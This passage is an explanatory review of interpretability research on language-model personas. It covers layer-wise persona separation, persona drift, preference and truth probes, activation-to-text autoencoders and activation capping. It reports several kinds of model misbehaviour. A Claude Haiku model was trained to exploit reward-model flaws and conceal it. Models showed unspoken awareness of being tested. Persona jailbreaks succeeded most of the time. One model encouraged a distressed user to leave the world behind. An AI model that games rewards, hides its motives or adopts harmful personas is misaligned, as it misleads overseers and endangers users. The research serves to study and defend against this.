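
### Which layers separate personas, and which personas overlap

Lu and colleagues mapped personas using activations from the middle layer. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in three smaller models, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. These models processed short statements that a person with a given outlook would or would not make, such as "I am often late for meetings and deadlines" for someone who is not conscientious, rather than playing roles. The 14 outlooks comprised five personality traits, five ethical theories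 and four political positions, each with 300 matching and 300 non-matching statements. Cintas and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each statement and measured how well matching and non-matching statements separated after principal component analysis.

They conclude that personas differ strongly only in the final third of the layers. The evidence for this is good in Llama. For agreeableness, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31, the last. Distance alone proves little, because activations tend to get longer as successive layers add to the residual stream. The silhouette score avoids this problem. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the other group, the score is

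$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The clustering score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, and it stays the same if all distances double. In Llama, it rose from 0.50 to 0.79 for agreeableness and also rose for the other 13 outlooks.

In Mistral, by contrast, silhouette scores fell between layer 1 and layer 31 for all 14 outlooks, even as the distances grew. For moral nihilism, the distance rose from 0.13 to 5.07 while the score dropped from 0.53 to 0.18. Granite's scores rose, but some of its distances are hard to believe. At the last layer, the distance was 27,948 for virtue ethics and about 17 for deontology. A few extreme activations could produce the larger figure. The claim about the final third therefore holds clearly for one of the three models.

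It also doesn't conflict with other work that uses middle layers, since the layer where a trait is easiest to read is not always the best place to change it.

To study overlap, Cintas and colleagues used only Llama's last layer, where an activation has 4,096 coordinates. Their method, Deep Scan, starts from the values each coordinate takes on non-matching statements, then searches for the set of coordinates and matching statements that together differ most from those values.

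The five ethical theories shared 719 of the coordinates found in this way, or 17.6% of the activation, and each theory had only 15 to 57 unique coordinates. The four political positions shared 386 and had 84 to 227 unique coordinates each, while the five personality traits shared 312 and had 62 to 209 each. Cintas and colleagues infer that the model represents political views in places that are more separate from one another than those for ethical views.

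Vocabulary might explain part of this. Statements about ethical theories nearly all discuss what makes an action right or wrong, whereas conservatives and liberals often talk about different policies. Sharing coordinates also doesn't make two vectors similar. The vectors $(3, 0, 4)$ and $(4, 0, -3)$ are both nonzero only in the first and third coordinates, but their dot product is $12 - 12 = 0$, so they are perpendicular. The vectors for two ethical theories could likewise share all their nonzero coordinates and still be perpendicular.

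### Does the map help to count minds?

Beckmann and Butlin use this research to ask which entity would have the mind if language models have anything like minds, or if it is at least useful to describe them that way. One candidate is the model, but it takes part in many conversations at once and behaves very differently across them. Another is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation. They favour the virtual instance because attention carries information between the tokens of a conversation.

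A conversation can begin with a helpful assistant and end with a character that claims to be conscious. A single set of beliefs and desires would predict such a conversation badly, so Beckmann and Butlin add two views of what counts as a mind. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as a conversation stays within one persona, so this conversation contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce one persona, so every conversation with the assistant would involve the same mind.

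The argument for taking these views seriously has three premises. The first is that single directions in activation space change a model's behaviour in almost every context. The second is that those directions form a low-dimensional space, so a few coordinates specify a character's dispositions. The third is that this space contains discrete regions that the model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. If the third premise is true, one could count minds by counting these regions.

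The map supports the second premise, though Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. They also accept that a space with few dimensions need not divide into discrete regions. For example, three numbers specify any colour on a screen, but they don't determine how many distinct colours there are, because the shades run into one another.

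Role vectors are poorly suited to finding separate regions of activation space. Each vector is an average, which hides how widely the individual replies spread, and a gap between two roles may only mean that the list of roles included none in between. A better test would be to plot individual replies from many kinds of conversation and check whether few of them fall between the supposed regions.

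Beckmann and Butlin rely on other evidence for the third premise. They propose three regions: the assistant, the character that claims to be conscious, and an "evil" persona that models acquire after fine-tuning on various kinds of harmful advice. They are most confident about the assistant, because post-training is designed to concentrate the model's personas there and the model moves away only under pressure from the conversation. For the evil persona, they cite the finding that different training sets shift models in highly correlated directions. But models can shift in similar directions without ending up in a region with a boundary. Lu and colleagues also found that a reply's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest user message, which fits poorly with regions that are hard to leave, though user messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation.

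Beckmann and Butlin's own distinction between deep personas and shallow roles raises a further difficulty. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Lu and colleagues built their map from prompted roles. If most of those are shallow, the map may reveal little about how deeper personas are arranged.

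In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin also replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts towards claiming to be conscious, once normally and once while holding the model's replies near the assistant end of the axis. The projections onto the axis during the user's messages were almost the same in both runs. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis represents the user during those messages. If so, a position on the axis describes whoever is speaking, so it cannot by itself identify a mind belonging to the model.

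They reply that the model will still return to its persona on its next turn. In a second test, they edited the keys and values stored from the assistant's earlier turns, shifting them along the axis by about 15%. When they asked each model ten times who it was, the unedited model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always answered that it was a language model. This is evidence that a persona persists within a conversation through attention to its own past turns. The virtual instance view also predicts this continuity.

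Beckmann and Butlin conclude only that there are now three serious candidates instead of one. Of the two new ones, the geometry supports the instance-persona view better than the model-persona view. The instance-persona view needs a way to tell when a character has changed enough to count as another, and a large move in activation space could serve, even if the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The model-persona view needs a way to identify the same persona in separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider discrete regions indispensable for this, but the geometric evidence has not shown that any exist.

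### What an arrangement cannot show

The order of the components depends on the list of roles as well as on the model. Suppose fantastical and professional roles form two tight groups a distance $D$ apart, with a share $p$ of the roles in the fantastical group. The variance along the line between them is

$$p(1-p)D^2.$$

With $D = 10$ and equal groups, this variance is 25. If only 5% of the roles are fantastical, it is 4.75. If the roles also vary in formality, with a variance of 10 in a perpendicular direction, then formality is the second component for the balanced list but the first for the 5% list, even though the model is the same. Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write both the role list and the trait list used by Lu and colleagues, so the agreement between the two maps is weaker support than agreement between independently written lists would be.

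Lu and colleagues chose questions that different characters would answer differently, and the roles might lie much closer together if the model were solving equations. A ghost and a consultant also write differently, so averaging activations over their words will separate them even if only style changed. One could test this by having the default persona write theatrical prose while still presenting itself as an AI assistant, and checking where its activations fall.

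Principal component analysis can also miss personas that the model represents nonlinearly. Lu and colleagues think that the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a single direction is probably flawed, and that the weights may hold aspects of the Assistant that never appear explicitly in the activations.

Even a perfect map of persona directions would leave open whether the model uses them. The vectors on the map are averages of activations from completed replies, so they can't show whether different activations would have changed a reply.

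## Evidence from prediction: what can be read from the activations

A role prompt moves a model away from its default persona immediately. Lu and colleagues also looked for slower movement in conversations where no system prompt assigned the model a role.

### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in these conversations. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, so that the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of one simulated user. The conversations covered four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about the user's troubles, and philosophical talk about AI. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with 20 topics for each of five user characters.

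For every turn, Lu and colleagues averaged the reply activations over all the conversations that reached it. They projected this average onto the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role to the default persona. The projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the default persona's usual range. It fell much further towards the role-playing end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift and found it in all three models, with all three simulated users.

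The curves are averages across conversations, so a smooth decline could come from gradual change in every conversation or from sudden jumps at different turns in different conversations. Some of the movement may be appropriate, since a person describing a panic attack needs a different tone from a person whose code won't compile.

### Does the model carry its persona forward?

Where a reply falls on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest user message, rather than on drift that the model carries from turn to turn. Lu and colleagues used a small text-embedding model to turn about 15,000 user messages per target model into vectors, then fitted a regression to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

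The second number looks like a failure, but a model with no memory of its earlier position would produce it too. Suppose the position at turn $t$ is a function of the latest message plus independent noise, $p_t = f(u_t) + e_t$. The change since the last turn then depends on two messages, and the regression sees only one of them. If the message explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in position, and the values of $f$ for successive messages correlate at $\rho$, the share of the change that the latest message can explain linearly is

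$$R^2_{\Delta} = \frac{R^2\,(1-\rho)^2}{2\,(1-\rho R^2)}.$$

With $R^2 = 0.65$, the middle of the reported range, this gives 0.33 if the messages are unrelated and 0.10 if their correlation is $\rho = 0.55$. A correlation of that size is plausible because people tend to stay on a subject.

However, the two regressions can't rule out a persona that persists. A distressed user usually keeps writing distressed messages, so the latest message is correlated with earlier ones, and its estimated effect includes whatever the earlier turns contributed. The data also mix four domains with different typical positions, so a message that mentions a unit test predicts a position near the assistant end partly because it identifies the domain. A cleaner experiment would put the same message after different histories and compare the replies.

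There is some evidence that earlier turns affect a model's persona. When Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored keys and values from those turns, the model changed its answer about who it was. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result, because a model computes its persona afresh for each reply from the text so far and the cache. If the latest message has the most weight in that computation, a request for a spreadsheet formula should bring a drifted model most of the way back to its usual persona.

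Lu and colleagues also grouped the messages by meaning. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-tos kept models near the assistant end. Messages led to low projections when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experience, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. One user wrote about their hands shaking in a pottery class. The user didn't ask the model to take on a new character, so a filter for role-play instructions would miss the message.

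### From distance to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a low projection predicts bad behaviour. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to get 2,750 opening turns, and measured the projection of each reply. After each opening turn they tried 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The projection on the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate between opening turns. Replies with a high projection, near the assistant end, very rarely preceded harmful ones, while replies with a low projection could precede either kind, so a high projection is the more reliable signal of what follows.

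The roles "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A projection onto a single axis can miss such a difference because it drops everything at right angles to that axis. For example, if the axis is $(1, 0)$, the points $(-4, 3)$ and $(-4, -3)$ both project to $-4$, though they are 6 units apart. More coordinates would presumably separate the two roles, but a single axis is attractive for monitoring because it is simple.

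A person could have made the same forecast more accurately by reading the word "demon" in the prompt. The projection would be more useful in conversations that drift without such a word, but the harm experiment used explicit role prompts.

### A direction that follows preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, made the comparison with the text itself part of their design. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to do. From many such choices among 6,000 tasks, they fitted a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility $\mu$ from the activation $x$ at the token that closes the user's message:

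$$\hat\mu = w^{\top}x + b.$$

On tasks outside the training set, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlation stayed above 0.83 when the probe predicted utilities for a topic excluded from its training. A probe could predict utilities well by detecting a task's topic, such as mathematics, without detecting how the model values the task. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which encode a task's content but not how Gemma or Qwen values it. This baseline predicted the utilities less well.

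The more telling experiment changes the persona and keeps the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply into each conversation, and applied the probe at the end of that reply. With Gemma in its default persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones. Under a prompt for an evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. With the text-embedding baseline, the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01, but harmful tasks still scored lower. So the words of the evil prompt account for some of the shift, and the model's activations contain further information about which tasks the persona would favour.

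The probe also transfers between personas. Across seven personas, a probe trained on any one predicted each of the others' choices better than assuming that the two personas agree. In the most extreme case, the evil persona's utilities correlate with the default persona's at $-0.15$, but the probe trained on the default persona predicts them with a correlation of $+0.24$. The sign is different, but the prediction is weak and explains about 6% of the variance.

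A probe that doesn't respond to the persona can still correlate with the evil persona's utilities more strongly than the default persona's utilities do. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe which only reproduced the default persona's preferences could not, but this doesn't strictly follow. Suppose the default persona's utility is $a + b$, where $a$ is how interesting a task is and $b$ is how harmless it is, and the evil persona's is $a - b$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, the two utilities have a correlation of zero, but a probe that picked up only $a$ would correlate with both at 0.71. The change of sign on harmful tasks is better evidence that a probe responds to the persona, because a probe that registered only how interesting a task is would not be expected to change sign.

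Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other, at 6% of the typical activation length. The model then chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same vector also changed choices under the other six personas they steered, and on open-ended prompts it seemed to make the evil persona more evil. The direction therefore seems to represent something like what the current persona considers good, so a monitor that treated a high reading as a sign of good values would fail to catch an evil persona.

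The probe read preferences best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23 and hardly at all outside layers 17 to 26. By layer 32, the choice between tasks may already have been made, and the probe may be detecting its consequences.

### A personality score from activations

Personality is harder to measure than preferences, which can be checked against choices. Models' answers to personality questionnaires change with the wording of the questions. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use activations to get a steadier score for the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

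They run the model under three prompts for each trait, one that promotes it, one that suppresses it and one that is neutral, and average the activations over each set of replies. Call the three means $h_+$, $h_-$ and $h_0$. The trait vector is $h_+ - h_-$, and the position of the neutral mean along it is

$$c = \frac{(h_0 - h_-)\cdot(h_+ - h_-)}{\lVert h_+ - h_- \rVert^2}.$$

A judge model rates the trait-promoting and trait-suppressing replies from 0 to 100, with averages $s_+$ and $s_-$. The model's score is then

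$$\hat s = s_- + c\,(s_+ - s_-).$$

In the worked example from the section on extraction, the means with and without the trait were $(3, 10, 4)$ and $(0, 10, 0)$. If the neutral mean is $(2, 10, 1)$, then $c = 10/25 = 0.4$. If the judge ratings are 90 with the trait and 10 without it, the score is 42.

Ma and colleagues repeated each measurement with ten sets of reworded prompts. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the standard deviation across rewordings:

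| Trait | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's rating of open answers | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 86.0 ± 3.4 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Agreeableness | 85.4 ± 2.2 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| Neuroticism | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation score varies least in every row, and the same holds for the other models, but a steady score can still be inaccurate. For neuroticism, a judge who reads the model's writing gives it 12, while the activation score is 32. If the activation score is meant to capture how the model behaves without a persona prompt, the judge's 12 is closer to an observation of that behavior. Ma and colleagues mainly claim that the score reduces variance, not that its value is calibrated, and their comparison doesn't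 test whether it predicts the model's later behavior.

The method depends on linearity in two ways. First, it assumes that the neutral mean lies near the line between the two extremes, which Ma and colleagues concede may be false. A violation wouldn't show in the score, because a neutral mean of $(2, 50, 1)$ would also score 42 despite lying 40 units off the line. Second, it assumes that a step of a given length along the line always changes the trait by the same amount. Ma and colleagues offer a theory of why trait vectors behave linearly, but the theory assumes that trait scores respond linearly to small shifts in the activations, and the shift between a model told to be anxious and one told to be calm may not be small. If anxious behaviour appears suddenly somewhere past the midpoint, a model at position 0.3 could show hardly any of it, which would fit the gap in the last row.

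### Turning an activation into text

All of these methods require a researcher to name in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe whatever an activation contains. They work at Anthropic and applied the method to several Claude models.

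A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of one of its input tokens and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from that description alone. A description is good if the estimate is close to the original activation.

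Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, and the two parts learned to go from activation to summary and back. Reinforcement learning followed, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions while the reconstructor kept improving on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

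$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after imitation and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

The descriptions contain a good deal about the user, including traits such as gender or occupation that a reader could infer from the conversation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply, as though the user were a Russian speaker writing in a second language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

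Activations also contain information that the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and checked whether any description of their activations referred to the situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, this happened in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Adding a vector for being under evaluation raised the rate, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. However, the measure can't always distinguish a model that suspects a test from one that is discussing tests. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

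The result most relevant to summary vectors comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the verbalizer to the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The descriptions referred to reward-model flaws, sometimes even after generic questions. A motive that came from fine-tuning and appeared nowhere in the prompt thus seems to be readable at a single position, before the reply begins. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so its own weights already held knowledge of the motive, and the activation may only have triggered that knowledge. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the reward-model theme.

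The verbalizer invents details at a substantial rate, and more training doesn't reduce it. For example, given a passage on Korean royal history, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Its claims were right more often about broad themes than about specifics, and more often when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens than when they appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input, because they had no text against which to check claims about what the model suspects or intends.

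The verbalizer can also add its own inferences to a description. If an activation holds only "the user mentions vodka and loneliness", a capable language model might add "Russian", which a linear probe could not do. The descriptions are lossy too, since an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. In a test with a rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 at a better-chosen layer.

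### Readable but not used

A probe can closely track a persona even if the persona doesn't influence the answer through what the probe reads. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this with truth probes, linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500 and judged statements that people believed at the time but that are now known to be false.

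The models called 3 to 6% of these statements true without the persona and 41 to 89% true with it. The persona also shifted the probe readings towards "true". One might conclude from the readings alone that the persona changes what the model represents as true, and that the model then answers accordingly.

Ghosh checked the second step by removing the truth directions from the activations. This reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%. If the persona raised the share of falsehoods a model calls true from 5% to 65%, even the largest reduction would lower that share only to about 57%. A second probe was trained at the position where the model produces its answer, and its readings correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94. Removing its direction reduced the effect by only 1 to 18%. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

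Such a high correlation is compatible with such a small effect because the persona prompt can shift the truth reading and the answer by separate routes. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less so of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A model may also hold the same information in several directions, as Malik and ElSherief found for prompted styles, so removing a few might change little even if the model does use some representation of truth. The experiment does show that these models don't need the particular directions the probes found.

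Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also use truth probes on historical personas in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Their control, explained in a post of the same title, compares statements the historical figure would have believed with statements on the same topic that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a difference between them should reflect the persona and not the facts. Beckmann and Butlin report that the models' representations of truth stayed largely intact in this work, whereas Ghosh's probe readings shifted. The control may explain the disagreement, because without it a persona that pushed every reading towards "true" would look like a change of belief. On either result, the truth direction does little to explain what the models say in character.

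Adding Gilg and colleagues' preference vector showed that it can change choices, whereas removing Ghosh's truth directions showed that the answers don't depend on them. A lie detector might flag assertions that a model's activations mark as false. It would rarely flag the 1500 scholar, because the readings change with the assertions, and correcting the readings would leave most of the false answers in place.

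## Evidence from steering: what changes when a vector is added or limited

Steering shows whether a vector can change a model's behaviour, but not whether the model normally relies on that vector. Suppose the harmfulness of a reply is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is an activation with two coordinates and $w = (1, 1)$. Adding $(2, 0)$ raises harmfulness by 2, so a researcher can control harmfulness effectively through the first coordinate. A persona prompt might shift the activation by $(0.1, 2)$, which raises harmfulness by 2.1, but only 0.1 of that comes through the first coordinate. To learn whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to block it and see whether the prompt loses its effect, as Ghosh did with the truth directions.

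### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues steered their three chat models along the Assistant Axis, at a middle layer and at every token, to test whether moving away from the assistant end makes a model more likely to take on another identity. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because unsteered models usually accept these roles while still calling themselves an AI.

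Each role had four system prompts and five questions about identity, such as "What is your name?". A judge model sorted the replies by who seemed to be speaking. The main categories were an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", and a mystical voice.

All three models gave up the assistant identity more often when steered away from it, but the identities they adopted differed. Llama gave it up most often, and its new identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and usually adopted nonhuman characters. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, and it made up biographical details. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, unsteered Qwen named the Alibaba lab that developed it, whereas steered Qwen answered that it was born in São Paulo. When playing a debugger, steered Qwen claimed to be Alex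 Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

The vector therefore seems to weaken the model's tendency to present itself as an AI without determining which persona the model adopts instead. The system prompt supplied the occupation, and whether the persona is a human or a program seems to depend on the model.

With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical style full of mystical imagery. In the role of a judge, Gemma produced the line "I am the gavel", and in the role of a planner, Llama generated the name Ka'zion for itself. Qwen's output also became mystical under the strongest steering, though it often continued to describe invented human lives as its own.

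The definition of the axis suggests one explanation. If $\bar m$ is the mean of the role vectors, then $v_{\mathrm{axis}} = m_{\mathrm{default}} - \bar m$, and moving $k$ times that distance away from the default persona gives

$$m_{\mathrm{default}} - k\,v_{\mathrm{axis}} = (1-k)\,m_{\mathrm{default}} + k\,\bar m.$$

At $k = 1$ the activation reaches the average role. At $k = 2$ it has moved twice as far from the default persona, to a point that may not correspond to any role. The theatrical voice could exaggerate whatever separates the average role from the assistant. If so, its style depends on which roles Lu and colleagues included. They scaled their steering to the typical length of an activation rather than to the distance between the two means, so it is unclear at what strength the activation passes the average role.

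The exact direction affects the style. When Lu and colleagues steered along the first principal component of the role vectors instead, Qwen invented human lives more often and became mystical less often. The effects were otherwise similar. Random vectors of the same length would be a more informative comparison, because they would show how much of the strange behaviour comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

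### Steering base models

The geometric evidence for base models came only from the base version of Gemma processing text that the chat model had written. Steering shows how these directions affect the text a base model generates. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength.

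Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions in the voice of helpful humans, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer about a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other traits changed differently in the two models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

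Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The evidence supports the first claim well for these two models. The second is less certain because an opening like "My job is to" suggests a human speaker, so a base model that also represented AI assistants might rarely mention them after it.

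### Steering against persona attacks

Some attacks on chat models work by changing the persona. A system prompt casts the model as a character who would willingly help with something harmful, and the user then asks for that kind of help. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of system prompts and questions from a dataset that covers 44 kinds of harm. The attacks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the system prompts, the models gave harmful replies to the questions only 0.5 to 4.5% of the time.

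Steering towards the assistant end made harmful replies much rarer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models mostly answered a harmless version of the question. For example, when Qwen was given the role of a business owner who evades taxes and was asked how to reduce overheads, the steered model gave ordinary advice about supplier contracts and outsourcing. Steering in the opposite direction raised the rate of harmful replies slightly, but the rate was already high.

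### Capping: moving only the activations that have strayed

Plain steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those already typical of the default persona. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection onto the Assistant Axis is too low.

Let $v$ be the axis scaled to length 1, $h$ an activation and $\tau$ the lowest projection allowed. The aim is to make the smallest change to $h$ that brings its projection up to at least $\tau$. Any movement at right angles to $v$ would make the change larger without affecting the projection, so the new activation must have the form $h + cv$. Because $v \cdot v = 1$, its projection is $h \cdot v + c$. If $h \cdot v$ is already at least $\tau$, the smallest change is $c = 0$. Otherwise it is $c = \tau - h \cdot v$. Both cases fit into one formula:

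$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

The worked example from the section on extraction used the unit direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the activation $(2, 10, 1)$, which has a projection of 2. With a cap of $\tau = 5$, $\min(2 - 5, 0) = -3$, so the formula adds $3v$ and gives $(3.8, 10, 3.4)$, which projects to exactly 5. The activation $(5, 10, 5)$ projects to 7, so $\min(7 - 5, 0) = 0$ and the formula leaves it unchanged. Plain steering by $3v$ would have raised its projection to 10. Although it is called a cap, $\tau$ is the minimum projection this formula allows. Replacing min with max makes it the maximum.

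The formula works only if the vector has length 1. With the unscaled difference $(3, 0, 4)$ and the equivalent cap of 25, it would give the first activation a projection of 77 on the unit direction instead of 5.

To set the cap, Lu and colleagues measured projections for 912,000 replies, some in the default persona and most under prompts for other roles and traits. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as caps. The 25th percentile best balanced preventing harm with preserving abilities, and it was close to the default persona's average projection.

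That is surprisingly low for a persona at the extreme end of the first component, possibly because the sample includes many replies from the trait experiment, in which a model told to be methodical may lie further towards the assistant end than usual. The position of the cap also means that capping takes effect in normal use. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the cap, and the formula will shift them.

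Capping had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once. This may be because later layers can restore a shift that a single capped layer has removed. Lu and colleagues varied the depth and width of the capped range and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

### What capping achieved

Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona attacks by nearly 60% without an overall loss on four capability benchmarks, and some settings raised scores slightly. The benchmarks were IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping would weaken a model's soft skills.

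The 60% reduction is relative. If the attacks succeeded as often before capping as they did in the steering experiment, 26 to 35% would still succeed after capping, far more than the 0.5 to 4.5% without an attack.

Lu and colleagues also chose the cap, depth and width using the same kind of attacks and the same benchmarks on which they report results. Choosing the best of many settings makes the result look better than it would on new prompts. Chance alone probably inflates the result only slightly, since a success rate of 30% over 1,100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The more serious uncertainty is whether the same settings would work against attacks written differently. They also summed the changes across the benchmarks when selecting a setting, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

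Capping is better evidence than plain steering that the model uses the axis. If an attack succeeds by lowering the projection, keeping the projection at its usual level should block the attack. A reduction of nearly 60% suggests that much of the effect depends on low projections in the capped layers. By contrast, Ghosh's persona kept most of its effect on answers without the truth directions. The two experiments measure different behaviours, and capping may also make replies safer for reasons unrelated to how the attack works. Still, a direction that separates whole personas seems to affect what a model says in character more than a direction for truth does.

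The part of the axis that differs from the first principal component also seems to matter. In both Qwen and Llama, capping along the first principal component was less effective against the attacks than capping along the axis, even though plain steering along either direction had much the same effects.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with capping. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered something about AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen told the user they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind, while capped Qwen hedged and nudged them towards healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama encouraged a distressed user to leave the world behind, while capped Llama recognised an emergency. The replays kept the user's messages the same, but a real user would have responded differently to the capped replies. The replays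 therefore show that capping improved individual replies, but not whether it would lead to better outcomes.

In one of these conversations, the persona also recovered without any intervention. Qwen began as a broker of illegally obtained information, but its projection rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. This fits the earlier finding that a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message.

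### Scaling, adding and subtracting traits

A developer who wants to give a model a particular character, rather than make it more or less like the assistant, needs several directions. *PERSONA* (ICLR 2026) tests whether trait vectors can be combined by arithmetic. It uses ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. The table shows a judge's ratings from 0 to 100 for five of these traits at four steering strengths.

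| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that steering could only make it less so. Self-interest barely rose, which *PERSONA* attributes to safety training. That may be right, but developers don't want careless models either, and carelessness rose from 3 to 96. Another possibility is that the self-interest vector was poor. If the model rarely followed the prompts meant to make it selfish, there would have been few selfish replies to extract a vector from.

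The layer also makes a large difference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at strength 1, steering for carelessness scored 84 at layer 20 but 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25. Because the strength was the same at every layer, part of this gap may come from differences in vector length.

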